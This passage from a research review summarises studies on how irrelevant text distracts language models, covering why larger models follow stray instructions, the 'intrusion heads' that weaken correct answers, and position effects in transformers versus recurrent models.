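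The proposed explanation is that larger models are more inclined to interpret a stray remark as a request. To test this, Su and colleagues took 131 texts on which the largest model had failed badly. They computed how probable six smaller Qwen3 models found its distracted responses and the correct ones, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{distracted}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{correct}}}$$

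where PPL is perplexity. A ratio well above 1 means that the model finds the distracted response much less natural.

| Model size (billion weights) | Perplexity, correct response | Perplexity, distracted response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7 | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14 | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

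The ratio falls with size above 1.7 billion weights, as the explanation predicts, but it might fall even if the explanation is wrong. Larger models usually have lower perplexity on any text, and perplexity can't go below 1, so the two values tend to converge. The distracted responses also came from a large Qwen3 model, and other large Qwen3 models may predict text in its style better.

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 new examples gives better evidence that the weakness depends on training. It raised the pass rate of the 8-billion-weight model from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text came in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task came in the system prompt. The model's ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, so the ratio probably captures a small part of what changed. The training and test examples came from the same generator, so the model may have learned some of the generator's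 patterns, as BiDAF learned patterns in the distractors when Jia and Liang retrained it on them.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the pass rate of dense Qwen3 models, which use all their weights for every token, at sizes up to about 32 billion weights. It raised the pass rate of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the open ones, but neither was fully robust. Neither DistractionIF nor NoisyBench has published results for later generations.

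The two findings about size are compatible. Random documents seldom contain instructions, whereas DistractionIF tests whether a model can refrain from following instructions even though developers train models to follow them.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked inside five transformers for the cause of distraction. In one example, they placed various sentences before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", the model's raw score for that word before it converts scores into probabilities.

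| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A lower logit doesn't necessarily make the answer less likely, because the logits of other words may fall too. Across many facts, a short unrelated passage lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced its lead over the best competing word by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short passage increased the lead. Unrelated paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 0.7 to 1.3 in all five models.

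The added text did not erase what the models had stored at the word "Germany". Some attention heads, which are attention computations that run side by side in each layer, copied words from the added text to the position where the model produces its answer. Others, which look for an answer of the right type, largely ignored the unrelated words. The researchers then searched for heads that attended to the added text and also gave less support to the right answer than before. They call these "intrusion heads" and split the output of each into two parts:

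$$o_h = P_h + U_h$$

$P_h$ comes from the added text and $U_h$ from everything else. $P_h$ accounted for much of the increased support for words like "Computers", but it did little to reduce support for "Berlin" directly. That support fell mainly because $U_h$ contributed less.

Attention weights sum to one, so attention to "Computers" leaves less for the rest of the prompt. That can explain only part of the loss, because in Llama and Mistral most of the diverted attention had previously gone to the marker at the start of the input, not to the words of the question.

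To test whether these heads matter, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of them in each model from attending to the added text. If a head had given that text a share $a_h$ of its attention, its output becomes

$$o_h^{\text{mask}} = \frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

This removes $P_h$ and amplifies the remainder. With $a_h = 0.2$, for example, the remainder grows by 25%. They chose the heads based on simple factual prompts and then used them on four other tasks. In a separate test, they replaced the model's state at the answer position with the state from a run without the distracting text. The table gives the percentage of lost accuracy that each change recovered.

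| Task | About 10 heads blocked | 20 heads blocked | State replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

GSM-IC inserts one irrelevant sentence into a word problem, which lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%. Blocking ten attention heads raised it to 51%. Blocking twenty helped less, probably because some of the extra heads also retrieve useful information.

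The ten-head result is good evidence that these heads cause part of the damage. The 97.6% from replacing the state is less informative than it looks, because in three of the four models the state was replaced at layer 30 of 32. The undistracted run had completed nearly all its computation by then, so it is not surprising that using its state also restored its answer.

Blocking attention is not yet a practical fix either, because it doesn't identify which text is irrelevant. When useful and irrelevant text appeared together, blocking attention to both made the right answer less probable in three of the five models.

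The drop in the right answer's logit levelled off at about 50 added tokens, whereas an LSTM with a forget gate below 1 keeps losing information about earlier words as more words arrive. The drop was also about the same whether the added text came after the question or in the middle of it, but the damage to Maini and colleagues' final-state BiLSTM depended on the text's position.

The detailed analysis covers models with at most about 8 billion weights, but larger models are also distracted by irrelevant text. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the GSM-IC problems lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy at predicting the first token of the answer from 57.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90.0% to 84.0%.

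### Position effects across architectures

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared position effects in four transformers with those in Mamba, Falcon3-Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which mixes recurrent and attention layers. The study used random tokens and averaged over many prompts so that the meaning of the text could not cause differences between positions.

In the first experiment, the same token occurred several times, each time followed by different random tokens, and then once more at the end. All seven models raised the probability of tokens that had directly followed an earlier occurrence, but which occurrence they favoured varied by model. Mistral favoured late ones and Falcon3-Mamba early ones, while Gemma shifted from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern reliably separated the transformers from the recurrent models.

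The second experiment required the models to tell similar memories apart. Each prompt contained five groups of three tokens, separated by 200 random tokens. The middle token was the same in every group, and the first and last were unique. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one group, and the model had to predict the third. Retrieval tended to be weakest for groups in the middle of the prompt.

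The four transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the correct token the highest probability in most cases, while Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba were less reliable. RecurrentGemma's success may be due to its attention layers, since the whole prompt was only a little over 1,000 tokens. Mamba's small size (130 million weights) could explain its weak results, but Falcon3-Mamba has 7 billion weights, about as many as the transformers.

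The transformers and recurrent models behaved similarly but used different parts of their networks to do so. In the transformers, the behaviour depended heavily on induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Disabling the strongest of these heads reduced recall more than disabling random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons, though the differences in probability were tiny. In the recurrent models, disabling the 5% to 10% of channels that contributed most to recall did more harm than disabling random channels. This agrees with Airlangga and colleagues' experiment on the slow channels of Falcon Mamba.

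Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba did especially poorly on groups near the end of the prompt, whereas exponential decay would make groups near the start harder. Bajaj and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but the shared middle token may have made the groups hard to distinguish even when the state still held them.
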